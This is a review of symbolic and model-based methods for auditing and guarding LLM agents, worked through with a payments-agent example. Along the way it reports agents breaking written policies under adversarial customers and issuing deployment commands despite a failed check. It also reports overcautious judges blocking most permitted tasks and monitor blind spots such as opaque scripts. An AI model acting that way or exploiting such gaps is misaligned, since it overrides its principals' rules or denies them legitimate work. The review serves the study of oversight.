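# Auditing language models and AI agents with symbolic methods: the open problems

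## What a symbolic audit is and what it needs

A symbolic audit compares the recorded behaviour of a computer system with explicit rules. A logic solver, a rule engine, or a program that tracks the order of events makes the comparison. Software engineers developed these methods for conventional programs, whose events have fixed names and meanings. In the last few years, researchers have tried to apply them to language models and the agents built from them. The literature is still small. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, searched six databases in May 2026 and found 38 studies on how to specify, verify or enforce rules for such agents.

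### Models, agents and traces

A language model is a program that continues text. It receives a prompt and produces a reply piece by piece, using statistical patterns in its training text. The same prompt can produce different replies. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. A tool is an outside function that the developer has connected, such as a search engine, a database or a bank's payment service. A tool call is a single request that gives the tool's name and arguments. A trace is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and tool results. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) introduces a rule language for agent runs and represents each call by the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the call's position in the run.

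Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent has three tools, which read incoming invoices, ask a manager for approval, and send bank transfers. The company has a rule against transfers above $10,000 without human approval. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives almost the same rule as an example of what a financial application would need.

We can't tell from the outcome alone whether the agent followed this rule. An $18,000 invoice leaves the same line on the bank statement whether a manager approved it or nobody looked at it. Similarly, Elkoussy and Perez argue that an agent that sorts patients acts incorrectly if it skips a required check for contraindications, even if its recommendation is right.

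### Audit, monitor and guardrail

An audit checks recorded behaviour against stated rules after the fact. A monitor is a program that gives a verdict on a run while it is happening, and a guardrail is a monitor that can also block actions. In the payments case, an audit finds the unapproved transfer the next morning, a monitor flags it as the money leaves, and a guardrail stops the call before it reaches the bank.

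All of them share much of the same machinery. Alamdari and colleagues define a monitor as a program that computes a property of the history so far, and observe that a monitor can be turned into an auditor by running it on the first step of the log, then on the first two, and so on to the end. Elkoussy and Perez's software uses one set of rules both to score finished traces offline and to check an agent's proposed tool calls online. For the online check, it appends the proposed call to the trace so far and checks the result before the tool runs. If the call definitely breaks a rule, the software logs the breach, sends the agent a correction or blocks the call, depending on the rule's severity.

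Mistakes do more harm in some of these uses than in others. Any checker has a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs on which a rule fires. A false alarm in an audit takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while one in a guardrail delays a payment the company owes.

Audits, monitors and guardrails all check one run at a time. Model checking, a related technique, examines every run a system could produce, so it needs a precise description of the system beforehand. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) points out that checking observed runs requires no such description and therefore works on a black box. *SoK* (2026), an overview of formal methods for fact-checking, describes whole-system verification as currently impractical for any pipeline that contains a large language model, and treats checking single runs as a complement to it. Because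 an audit covers only the runs it checks, a clean audit of a thousand runs does not guarantee anything about the next one.

### The four inputs

A symbolic method needs a rule, a vocabulary, a record and a checker.

The rule must be written in a formal language, and in that form it is called a specification. A person can write it directly, or a language model can translate it from English, a step researchers call autoformalisation. The author builds the rule from a vocabulary of predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "a manager approved this transfer".

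The record is the trace. A labelling function must connect it to the vocabulary by deciding which predicates are true at each step. This is easy for the size of a transfer, since the amount is an argument of the tool call and a program can compare it with 10,000. Approval is equally easy to label if an approval tool returns yes or no, but much harder if the manager answers in a chat. Alamdari and colleagues count classifiers, unit tests, human feedback and language models among the possible labelling functions. The record may also need provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from. Without it, a manager's approval and the words "approved by management" in a supplier's email can look the same.

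The checker applies the rule. A few lines of code can check a limit on a single argument. An SMT solver can test a proposed transfer against a whole spending policy by deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together. Rules about order usually need a monitor that uses temporal logic, which has operators for order in time.

A checker is sound if every verdict it gives is correct under stated assumptions, but those assumptions can be demanding. Alamdari and colleagues prove their checker sound assuming a perfect labelling function, one that never assigns a wrong predicate and never misses a relevant one. The checker's logic cannot correct a wrong label, so if the labelling function mistakes the supplier's email for an approval, even a flawless checker will pass the payment.

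### Order in time

The payments rule concerns order, because the approval has to come first. Linear temporal logic, the usual choice for such rules, treats a run as a row of numbered steps, with some predicates true at each step. Four of its operators are enough for most of the rules that auditors write for agents:

- **always p**: p holds at the present step and at every later one.
- **eventually p**: p holds at the present step or at some later one.
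- **p until q**: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step from now up to that one.
- **once before p**: p holds at the present step or at some earlier one.

Some of these operators are defined in terms of others. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) gives the standard definitions, in which "eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means "not eventually not p". "Once before" is defined in the same way from "since", the backward-looking counterpart of "until".

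With these operators the payments rule becomes: always, for every payment x, if the agent transfers more than $10,000 for x, then once before a human approved x. In symbols, with G for "always" and O for "once before":

G ∀x ( transfer(x) ∧ amount(x) > 10,000 → O approved(x) )

The phrase "for every payment x" goes beyond plain linear temporal logic, which has no variables. Elkoussy and Perez's language includes variables, and their checker handles them by collecting the relevant items from the trace, substituting each one into the formula, and checking the resulting formulas separately.

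Some rules also require arithmetic. Another example from Alamdari and colleagues forbids transactions that exceed an account's daily limit. If the limit applies to the day's total, the checker has to add up the amounts. *SoK* notes that the basic temporal logic of past events lacks numeric aggregation, though richer monitoring languages have it.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

Once a run is over, the formula is either true or false of it, but a monitor must judge a run still in progress without knowing how it will continue. Bauer and colleagues therefore give the monitor three possible verdicts. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation could satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "undecided" otherwise. Their example is a rule that a bad event must not happen until a program has called its set-up function. The verdict is "undecided" until one of the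 two happens. It then becomes permanently "violated" if the bad event came first, or permanently "satisfied" if the set-up call did.

They consider a plain true or false misleading here, because a tester needs to distinguish a rule that has been met from one that the system may still break. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains that a monitor observes only the beginning of a behaviour, and logics for completed runs do not fit beginnings. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and judge it by a logic for finite traces. This two-valued approach suits an auditor with a closed log, but a guardrail acts before the log closes, so it needs the third verdict for rules that the agent may still break.

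Here is a run of the payments agent in six steps.

| Step | What the trace records | Predicates that hold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the inbox and finds invoice A for $4,000 and invoice B for $18,000 | none | undecided |
| 2 | The agent sends $4,000 for A | transfer(A) | undecided |
| 3 | The agent asks a manager about B; the result is "approved" | approved(B) | undecided |
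| 4 | The agent sends $18,000 for B | transfer(B), amount(B) > 10,000 | undecided |
| 5 | The agent reads the inbox again and finds invoice C for $12,500 | none | undecided |
| 6 | The agent sends $12,500 for C | transfer(C), amount(C) > 10,000 | violated |

A checker can do this with a single list of the payments that a human has approved. The transfer at step 2 is below the threshold, so the condition does not apply. Step 3 adds B to the list. The transfer at step 4 is above the threshold, but it passes because B is on the list. At step 6, C is not on the list, so the check fails. This verdict is final because approving C later cannot change what happened before step 6. The formula needs the variable x to match each payment to its own approval. If it required only some earlier approval, the approval of B would have satisfied it at step 6.

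If the run had stopped after step 5, an auditor would have recorded compliance. A monitor at that point reports "undecided", and it will never report "satisfied" for this rule while the agent can make another transfer. On the same trace, the rule "No transfer until the agent has read the inbox" is satisfied at step 1, and the monitor can stop checking it. The rule "The agent must eventually pay every invoice it receives" stays undecided throughout the run, since the agent can still pay an open invoice and a new one can still arrive. Elkoussy and Perez leave rules like this to the audit of the finished trace.

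The payments rule is therefore convenient to enforce. It has the form "always" followed by a condition on the past alone. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) relies on a known result that every safety property (a claim that a given bad event never happens) can be written in this form. A monitor can detect a violation of such a property at the earliest possible moment if the log's record of the past is complete.

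### Where such checks succeed, and what agents change

Symbolic checks do well where events have types, the vocabulary is closed and the rules are settled. Access control meets all three conditions. A request names a person, a resource and an operation, and the policy uses the same terms. *Access Control Synthesis for Physical Spaces* (2016) translates constraints on access into conditions that each request either meets or fails. Business processes are similar. Workflow software logs named events, and analysts compare the log with a model of how the process should run. Elkoussy and Perez trace their own language back to DECLARE, a 2007 framework that states such models as temporal constraints on finite traces.

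Audits of small aircraft controllers check the controller itself for every input, without using a trace. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that can prove that a neural network for collision avoidance always orders a turn when another aircraft enters a set radius. The network takes in a few numbers and outputs one of a few commands, and the safety condition is a statement about those numbers. The network is also small enough for a solver to handle.

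An agent's tool calls are still typed events, with names and arguments that a program can read, but its messages are not. Alamdari and colleagues observe that traditional monitoring assumes fully observable propositions with well-defined meanings, while a language model outputs unstructured text that somebody or something has to interpret. When the manager writes "fine, but check the account number first", it is not obvious whether the predicate "approved" is true.

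Open-ended tools remove the closed vocabulary. If the company gives its agent a web browser, the agent can pay an invoice through the bank's website, and a checker that recognizes only the transfer tool will register the payment as a series of clicks. The rules also become less settled, because a company writes its payments policy in English for employees who can ask what it means. It may never have decided whether two $6,000 transfers for one invoice count as a single transfer.

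*Position*, a paper that argues for combining language models with formal methods, notes that traditional expert systems usually treat anything not stated to be true as false. For the payments agent, this means that an approval missing from the record counts as no approval, so the checker raises a false alarm whenever a manager has agreed by telephone. This matters in practice because *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that approvals, timestamps and state changes were largely absent from the public recordings of agent runs that it examined.

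Some rules are affected more than others. A cap on the amount of a transfer is almost unaffected, as long as all transfers go through one tool. The approval rule still works if approvals go through a tool too. But one of the customer-service rules that Alamdari and colleagues propose requires the system to greet the customer warmly before anything else. The logic of that rule is trivial, and the whole difficulty is in labelling what counts as a warm greeting.

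### Verification, traceability and correction

Guo and colleagues treat auditing as more than checking traces. They object that current standards for managing AI risk cover whether a company has procedures in place, but not whether the system's decisions are correct. They propose that engineers build auditing into a system as a capacity with three parts. Verification is proof that the system keeps to a rule. Traceability is a log from which a person can reconstruct how the system reached a decision. Correction is the ability to repair the system's behaviour without retraining the model. For the payments agent, the table of steps and verdicts above provides a modest form of traceability, and a company that lowers its threshold to $5,000 makes a correction by editing one number.

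The framework differs from trace checking in what it requires of verification. Guo and colleagues ask for a guarantee over all possible inputs, though they accept that no current tool can give one for a model with billions of parameters without drastically simplifying it. For language models, they instead recommend a wrapper that treats the model as an untrusted generator and runs symbolic checks before, during and after generation. A wrapper can guarantee only what passes through it, which is weaker than a guarantee about the model. They also grade designs in which a neural network turns raw input into symbols for a rule engine to reason over. These designs score high on traceability but low on verification, because nobody can prove that the network will pick the right symbols. An agent's labelling function has the same weakness if it is a language model.

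According to the survey, several challenges remain open. Methods that give strong proofs do not scale, which leaves only weaker assurance for large systems. Symbolic knowledge can also become outdated, so a system may consistently apply a regulation that is no longer current. Explanations may be unfaithful because the reasoning a system logs can differ from the computation that produced its answer, and existing benchmarks mostly measure the answer. Finally, properties that hold for each agent separately may fail when several agents work together, and the survey calls this composition problem fundamentally unsolved.

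Guo and colleagues submitted the survey to the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, whose website lists it as still being assigned reviewers. The survey's list of challenges is easier to accept than their hope that finance and medicine can follow the example of robotics. Rules for robots and vehicles can refer to positions, speeds and distances, but the survey leaves open whether other fields can formalise their requirements well enough.

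Researchers disagree about how to audit agents under these conditions. Some want to use logic to check every action before it takes effect, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves for its own system that every run that ends without an error complies with the specification. Others would use a model judge, a language model that reads the transcript and the rule in plain language and gives a verdict. Alamdari and colleagues use language models to label the events and logic to decide whether the events break the rule.

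## The case for writing rules in logic and checking each action against them

An agent usually gets its rules as text, in a prompt or a manual, and no outside program enforces them. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that "the agent is left to police itself". They and other researchers propose writing the rules in logic and having a separate program check every tool call before it runs.

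*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a checker for which "the same trace always yields the same verdict". If a company disputes a finding about its payments agent, it can rerun the check on the same log and get the same result. The checker also reports the broken rule and the action involved, so an engineer can look up both. No second model has to interpret the rule while the agent runs. Li and colleagues consider an independent check essential because an attacker can plant instructions in a document the agent reads, after which nobody can trust the agent's own reading of its rules.

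Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, adds that many of the errors are simple. He studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests under a written policy while a second language model plays the customer. Of 50 recorded runs by the model Qwen3, 7 failed, and in 3 of those the agent misapplied the policy. One customer wanted to cancel a booking, which the policy allowed within 24 hours of making it. The agent looked at the dates but ignored the times, and wrongly concluded that the booking was recent enough. A line of code that subtracts two timestamps would have caught this. Winikoff thinks formalising the policy would easily prevent such errors. His sample is small, though, and in one of the three cases the agent failed to cancel a flight it should have cancelled, which a program that only blocks forbidden calls can't prevent.

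*Position* makes the general argument that a system that is "usually right" differs in kind from one that is "provably right". Even if a model is 99.9% accurate, its users can't tell whether a particular output is correct, while a symbolic check determines this for each output. As evidence, the paper cites SATNet, a neural network that solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles similar to its training set but only 3.2% when fewer digits were filled in. The paper recommends symbolic checks when people can specify hard constraints, checking an answer is easy compared with finding it, and violations have serious consequences. The payments rule appears to meet these conditions, but the log of an agent's run, unlike a Sudoku grid, may not contain everything needed for the check.

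### A rule on a single call

The simplest checkers look at one proposed call at a time. AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, builds each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. For the payments agent, these could be:

- **Trigger:** the agent proposes a bank transfer.
- **Condition:** the amount is above $10,000.
- **Response:** hold the call and ask a manager.

When the agent proposes to send $18,000 for invoice B, the software matches the tool's name, compares the amount with the threshold and holds the call. This check needs no solver and takes almost no time. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, instead uses policies that list the calls an agent may make, with conditions on their arguments, and refuses all other calls.

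Such a rule has trouble with earlier approvals. In the previous section's run, the manager approved B at step 3, but at step 4 the amount is still above $10,000, so the rule holds the call and triggers another approval request. AgentSpec's language can express triggers that depend on order, but Li and colleagues object that it still evaluates each rule only when the trigger action comes up, without access to evidence elsewhere in the trace.

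A company that controls its own tools can sometimes avoid the problem by replacing a rule about the order of actions with a rule about one argument. For example, the transfer tool can require an approval number, which the payment service checks against the invoice. Winikoff similarly suggests building basic checks into the tools.

### A rule over the history

Agent-C, the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, keeps the whole trace and checks each proposed call against it. In its language, the payments rule would look roughly like this:

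```
before( send_transfer(invoice=x, amount=a),  a > 10000,
        r: request_approval(invoice=y),
        y == x && output(r) == "approved" )
```

The first line selects transfers above the threshold. The other two require an earlier approval request for the same invoice, with the result "approved". At step 6 of the example run, when the agent proposes to send $12,500 for invoice C, the check proceeds as follows:

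1. Agent-C reads the tool name and arguments that the model has written and checks their types.
2. It writes the five past events as logical facts. Position 3, for example, holds an approval request for B with the result "approved".
3. It adds the proposed transfer for C as position 6.
4. It translates the rule into a formula: for every position t that holds a transfer above $10,000, there is an earlier position t′ that holds a successful approval request for the same invoice.
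5. It sends the facts and the formula to an SMT solver, which decides whether they can all hold together.

The solver can fill in positions 7 and later in any way, but the formula for invoice C is still unsatisfiable, because t′ must come before 6 and the first five positions contain no approval of C. Agent-C therefore discards the call. At step 4, the same query succeeded with t′ = 3.

Agent-C therefore lets a call through even if the verdict on the run is still "undecided". Requiring "satisfied" would block harmless calls, because an agent could always break a rule later. The solver must still answer "satisfiable" before a call can run, so the call is blocked if the solver hits its two-minute time limit.

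When Agent-C rejects a call from an open-weight model, it can discard just that call and have the model write another from that point. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. If no attempt succeeds within a fixed limit, Agent-C replaces the call with an error message.

The developers' proof that error-free runs comply covers only the rule as written and the facts as supplied. It assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, so it doesn't cover a case where a clerk pays an invoice by hand at the same moment. Customer confirmations are a bigger concern. Some policies in the tests require a customer's explicit consent, and the developers added a tool that records it in the trace. The agent itself calls this tool, and if it does so when the customer hasn't agreed, the formula still holds.

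### Finding the call at fault

An "unsatisfiable" answer shows that something in the trace broke the rule but not which event, and a real log may have hundreds. VIGIL, the system by Li and colleagues, uses the solver to find the event responsible. It first turns each tool call into an event with a type, named arguments, a success or error status and a shortened output. It then expands the rule into one condition per event. For the payments run, the condition on event 6 is that if it is a transfer above $10,000, then one of events 1 to 5 is an approval of the same invoice.

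When these conditions contradict the recorded facts, the solver can return a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of conditions that together contradict the facts but no longer do if any one is removed. In the payments run, the core contains only the condition on event 6. VIGIL matches that condition to its event and reports the transfer for C.

A minimal core suits a guardrail, which needs to identify one call and stop it. In an audit of a finished log with two unapproved transfers, each violated condition contradicts the facts by itself, so a minimal core includes only one of them. To list every breach, the auditor has to remove that condition and run the query again.

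Like traditional expert systems, VIGIL treats anything missing from the record as something that never happened.

### What a finite run can settle

A program that watches a run and can stop it cannot enforce every rule. Schneider worked out the limits in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which both Li and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues build on. He derived three conditions that an enforceable policy must meet:

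- Whether a run complies depends on that run alone.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no continuation can repair it.
- A run that breaks the policy does so after finitely many steps.

Policies that meet all of these conditions are safety properties, and the payments rule is one. Some secrecy rules fail the first condition, because deciding whether an agent leaks a secret may require comparing the agent's run with another in which the secret was different.

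A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a confirmation follows each refund. No finite beginning of a run can violate it, because the confirmation could still come later.

A deadline changes this. VIGIL's language can require a response within a fixed number of events. Xiao and colleagues can require the agent's next action to be a particular tool call, and their monitor rejects any other action the agent proposes. Both requirements are safety rules, because a missed deadline is final. However, someone has to choose the deadline, and a confirmation that arrives one event late counts as a violation.

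The end of a session is a natural deadline for an agent's duties. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) have the agent finish each task by calling "done", and their software refuses the call while a duty remains open. If an agent tried to finish without paying an approved invoice, the software would refuse and suggest the payment. This goes beyond Schneider's setting, where the monitor could only halt the run. However, MENTOR stops refusing after a preset number of calls, and no monitor can make a manager answer a request for approval.

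MENTOR can give such suggestions because it analyzes the task beforehand as a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which chooses their results. At each point in the game, it marks the calls that break a rule at once or make a later breach unavoidable, and the calls that bring an open duty closer to completion. When it blocks a transfer, it returns the relevant sentence of the manual and the missing step. In Anand and colleagues' experiments, agents that received only a refusal often kept repeating the same blocked call.

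The checking method also affects how early a violation is detected. After each event, Xiao and colleagues' software simplifies and keeps the part of the rule that the run has yet to satisfy, rather than sending a growing trace to a solver. A check therefore doesn't need more computation as the trace grows, but the software sometimes reports a violation later than the earliest possible moment. The delay makes no difference in an audit, but a guardrail may need the verdict before the next call runs.

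### What the evaluations found

Agent-C's developers tested it on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks and 70% of ordinary airline tasks. On the adversarial retail tasks, it followed the policy in 24% and carried out the customer's forbidden goal in 29%. With Agent-C, it followed the policy in every task and carried out no forbidden goals. GPT-5 showed the same pattern but carried out fewer forbidden goals. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules unaided.

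The stricter regime generally didn't reduce the amount of useful work. Sonnet's share of ordinary tasks completed within the policy rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% in the airline domain. The smaller Qwen3-32B gained much more in retail, from 25.5% to 53.3%, but in the airline domain it did slightly better under AgentSpec (38.7%) than under Agent-C (35.8%). The main drawback was the extra time. With Qwen3-32B, an average ordinary task took 480 seconds instead of 333, or 44% longer.

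Agent-C's developers translated the policies into formulas and proved that runs under Agent-C obey them. If the grading used the same formulas, the perfect compliance scores show that the software works as proved, but not that the formulas express what the written policies meant. The figures for completed tasks are more informative because no theorem guarantees them.

Li and colleagues tested detection on 152 recorded runs, 72 with violations and 80 without, from two benchmarks of agents that use third-party skills (packages of instructions and tools). They labelled each run by comparing it with the skill's written rules.

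| Checker | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Model judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 | 5 |

VIGIL found far more violations than the others, but the model judge raised fewer false alarms. All 47 of Progent's false alarms were harmless calls missing from its list of permitted calls, which shows the weakness of relying on such a list. The test set favours VIGIL in one respect, since Li and colleagues built it around violations that involve order and the flow of values. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks through planted text, VIGIL scored 94.2% and the model judge 94.1% on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms.

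Much of VIGIL's advantage comes from extracting file names, options and other values from commands and scripts. When Li and colleagues removed this step but kept the same solver, the share of violations VIGIL found fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, slightly below the model judge's share.

A check took 4.38 seconds on average. The solver stage took only 0.27 seconds of that, and a language model translating the written rules took most of the rest. Checking the same action against the same translation gives the same verdict. The test used recorded runs, so it cannot show how many tasks an agent would have completed after VIGIL blocked a call.

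Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which they confirmed as violations. In one case, a Databricks skill told the agent to stop if a command-line program was older than a certain version. The agent's version check returned the wrong result, but the agent issued deployment commands anyway. In other cases, the skills themselves were flawed. NVIDIA acknowledged that a missing limit in one of its skills could lead an agent to submit expensive computing jobs repeatedly.

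The contract system of Xiao and colleagues adds a distinction between an agent's duties and the conditions its environment must provide. A contract has an assumption, such as that the policy service returns valid authorisations, and a guarantee, such as that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the system attributes the failure to the environment. The team tested the contracts with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service domains, using 40 tasks per domain. The unprotected agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks but refrained from only 32% of the forbidden ones. With the procedures in its prompt, it refrained from 94% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of the permitted ones. When a second model judged each call, the agent refrained from 98% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of the permitted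 ones, because the second model blocked so many legitimate calls. With the contracts, the agent refrained from 98% of the forbidden tasks and completed 90% of the permitted ones. The contracts added about 0.14 seconds to a typical task of two seconds.

The difference grew with the number of rules. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedures in its prompt completed only 18% of what it was permitted to do, while the agent under contracts stayed at 77% or above. With a weaker Gemini model, the prompted agent's safety score fell to 45%, while that of the agent under contracts stayed at 98%. This is strong evidence for keeping the rules outside the model, with two reservations. SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured trees of constraints, so the team could compile the contracts without interpreting prose. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs,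 whose software was the starting point for their system.

Anand and colleagues used a stricter measure, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts. In the banking domain of SOPBench (which they call by its earlier name, AgentOrca), MENTOR raised this probability from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1. Stronger models gained less. On the team's own benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62% to 77% on operations tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 23% to 26% on retail tasks, which is within the margin of error. MENTOR is less purely symbolic than the other systems because a language model labels the task description and any free-text tool results. The team reports that its most expensive labelling model costs 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per task and that the system adds negligible delay.

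### How much of a policy the rules can express

All these results concern rules that somebody managed to write in logic. For the three policies of τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that need facts from the company's database. We can't tell from this count what share of the policies the 37 rules cover. Agent-C could handle some of the omitted rules, because it can query a database through functions that the tool's developer supplies. How much of a policy a checker covers therefore depends partly on what data it can access.

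The 37 rules also differ greatly in importance. Xiao and colleagues applied them to recorded runs that had passed the benchmark's own test, which checks only the final state of the database. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 97% to 99% of these runs broke at least one rule, and it was the same one each time. That rule appears in all three policies and forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. The model scored zero in every domain on the strict measure, which requires four successful attempts without a violation. The verdicts are correct, but a company would care much more about an improper refund than about a badly timed message. A count of violations therefore means little until somebody decides how serious it is to break each rule.

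### Guaranteed safe AI and the formalism trap

These systems are meant to guarantee that no call that breaks a formal rule will run. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets a far more ambitious goal of quantitative guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. It proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm.

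Agent-C can guarantee that a recorded approval precedes every transfer above $10,000 by the payments agent. A more ambitious guarantee might be that the company will, with a stated probability, lose less than a given sum to fraud this year. Proving that would require a mathematical model of how suppliers, managers and criminals behave.

The main objection is that a proof covers only the formal model. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) described an early version of this objection, which it called the "formalism trap". Researchers who define fairness by a formula lose much of what the word means, since fairness also depends on procedure and context, and people dispute what it requires. A formula for approval can also leave out part of what the word means. Suppose a supplier forges a purchase order and the manager approves invoice C because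 of it. The predicate "approved" is true and the transfer satisfies the rule, yet the company has paid $12,500 to a fraudster. The predicate is also true if a manager clicks "approve" on forty requests without opening them, because the formula requires only a click, even though the company wanted someone to look at each invoice.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson raised a similar objection to proposals for guaranteed safety. He argued that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that for the most important threats, nobody has accurate enough models or complete enough data to use in them.

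VIGIL's mistakes show on a small scale how a solver can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer when its formal model doesn't match the world. One skill had a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. In another run, the rule required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that wrote the archive and deleted the file without the check. The trace recorded only the call to the script, so VIGIL missed the violation.

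Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantee is relative to the world model, but see this as a reason to write the model down, state its uncertainty and let others examine it. Testing also relies on assumptions, such as that next month's invoices will resemble those in the test set, but these often go unstated. Researchers who check agent traces make a narrower version of this argument. Li and colleagues state that they assume a complete record of tool calls, and that this record does not cover what happens inside an opaque script. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give evidence, but not proof, that a translated rule matches the manual. If the translation is wrong, an engineer can correct the formula, and the correction applies to every later run.

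This reply is convincing for rules about events that the company's own software produces, such as a transfer or a click on "approve". It is much weaker for a guarantee against fraud, and none of the systems evaluated above contains a world model that could support such a guarantee. Even for the simpler rules, engineers can only correct errors that somebody has noticed. Losing the word "bulk" made a rule too strict, which caused a false alarm that a user would see. But if a translation makes a rule too lax, the checker lets forbidden calls through and reports full compliance.

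## The case for language models as auditors

Some harms involve no forbidden tool call. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a customer-service chatbot that invented a refund policy, for which a tribunal held the company responsible. The paper also examines the standing instructions that developers give to 88 commercial AI products, one of which forbade the model to say it was an AI. The payments agent could do similar damage if it summarised invoice C for the manager but left out that the supplier's bank details changed last week. If the manager approved the invoice before the transfer, the run would still satisfy the rule. Detecting such an omission, like detecting bad advice or a leaked confidence, requires understanding the text.

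A model judge can read the text and needs no fixed list of predicates. It can also apply a new policy as soon as someone writes it. If the company decides that summaries must mention any change of bank details, it just adds a sentence to the policy. With a symbolic checker, engineers would first have to define a predicate for "mentions the change" and find a way to label it.

### How a model judge works

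*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) reproduces a complete prompt for a judge. It contains the user's request, background documents marked with their origin and trustworthiness, and the full trace, followed by a rubric. Under the rubric, the judge must assess separately whether the agent stayed within what the user authorised and whether it did anything unsafe, even if the user asked for it. The judge must identify the strongest evidence for and against a risk before it gives a score, in a fixed format that a program can read.

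*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, also describes judges that use tools to collect missing evidence before they decide. In the payments case, such a judge could open the supplier's file and compare the bank details itself. The survey found uneven gains from these abilities, although the benchmarks it used mostly test preferences between answers, not the search for evidence.

### Guard models that take a written policy

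Large models are slow and expensive to run on every message, so developers train smaller ones, called guard models, for this job. Most early guard models sorted text into fixed categories such as violence or self-harm, which do not cover a business rule like "Do not give discounts". *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) trains guards that accept any policy a user writes. Its training data contains 40,000 policies with simulated conversations that kept or broke them. GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because models are most accurate on single rules, and the guard learned to judge the whole policy at once. On 543 test conversations with new rules, the largest DynaGuard model reached an F1 score of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o mini and 13.1% for LlamaGuard3, which was built around fixed categories.

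DynaGuard was trained on conversations and does worse on records of agents at work. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, tested it on 1,000 recorded interactions under policies of 1 to 100 rules. It classified 64.1% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Their own guard, AdaGuard, is the same size. It classified 89.5% correctly and named exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1% of cases. They trained it on variants of the same case, such as one run under two thresholds, or one policy applied to a run with and without authorisation. *SingGuard* (2026) similarly trains a guard on the same content under changed rules. But on DynaGuard's test set, DynaGuard scored 80.1% and AdaGuard 76.8%. Each guard did better on the test its own developers built, so a company can't infer from either result how well a guard would handle the company's own policy.

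Two other guards select the relevant policy from a collection and then apply it. *RePolicy* (2026) does this for whole agent runs. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 cases and an average of 0.24 seconds for both steps, far less than VIGIL needed, though on different tasks. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compared a separate guard with an agent that had the policy in its prompt. The guard cut the share of successful attacks by 40% to 44% and rejected fewer harmless requests, but about 8% of attacks still succeeded.

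### Agreement with people

Several benchmark teams have compared their judge's verdicts with human labels. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests whether agents follow the written instructions in their skills. *LPS-Bench* (2026) covers agents doing long tasks on a computer, and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests whether agents respect stated limits on their authority. *DailySafe* (2026) covers everyday conversations that include images.

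| Benchmark | Judge | Sample | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillForgeBench* | GPT-5.5 | 941 decisions on 50 tasks | 96% |
| *LPS-Bench* | DeepSeek-R1 | 210 runs | 96.2% |
| *DailySafe* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 conversations | 89.7% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | GPT-5.4 | 160 runs, each with two human labels | 78.1% |

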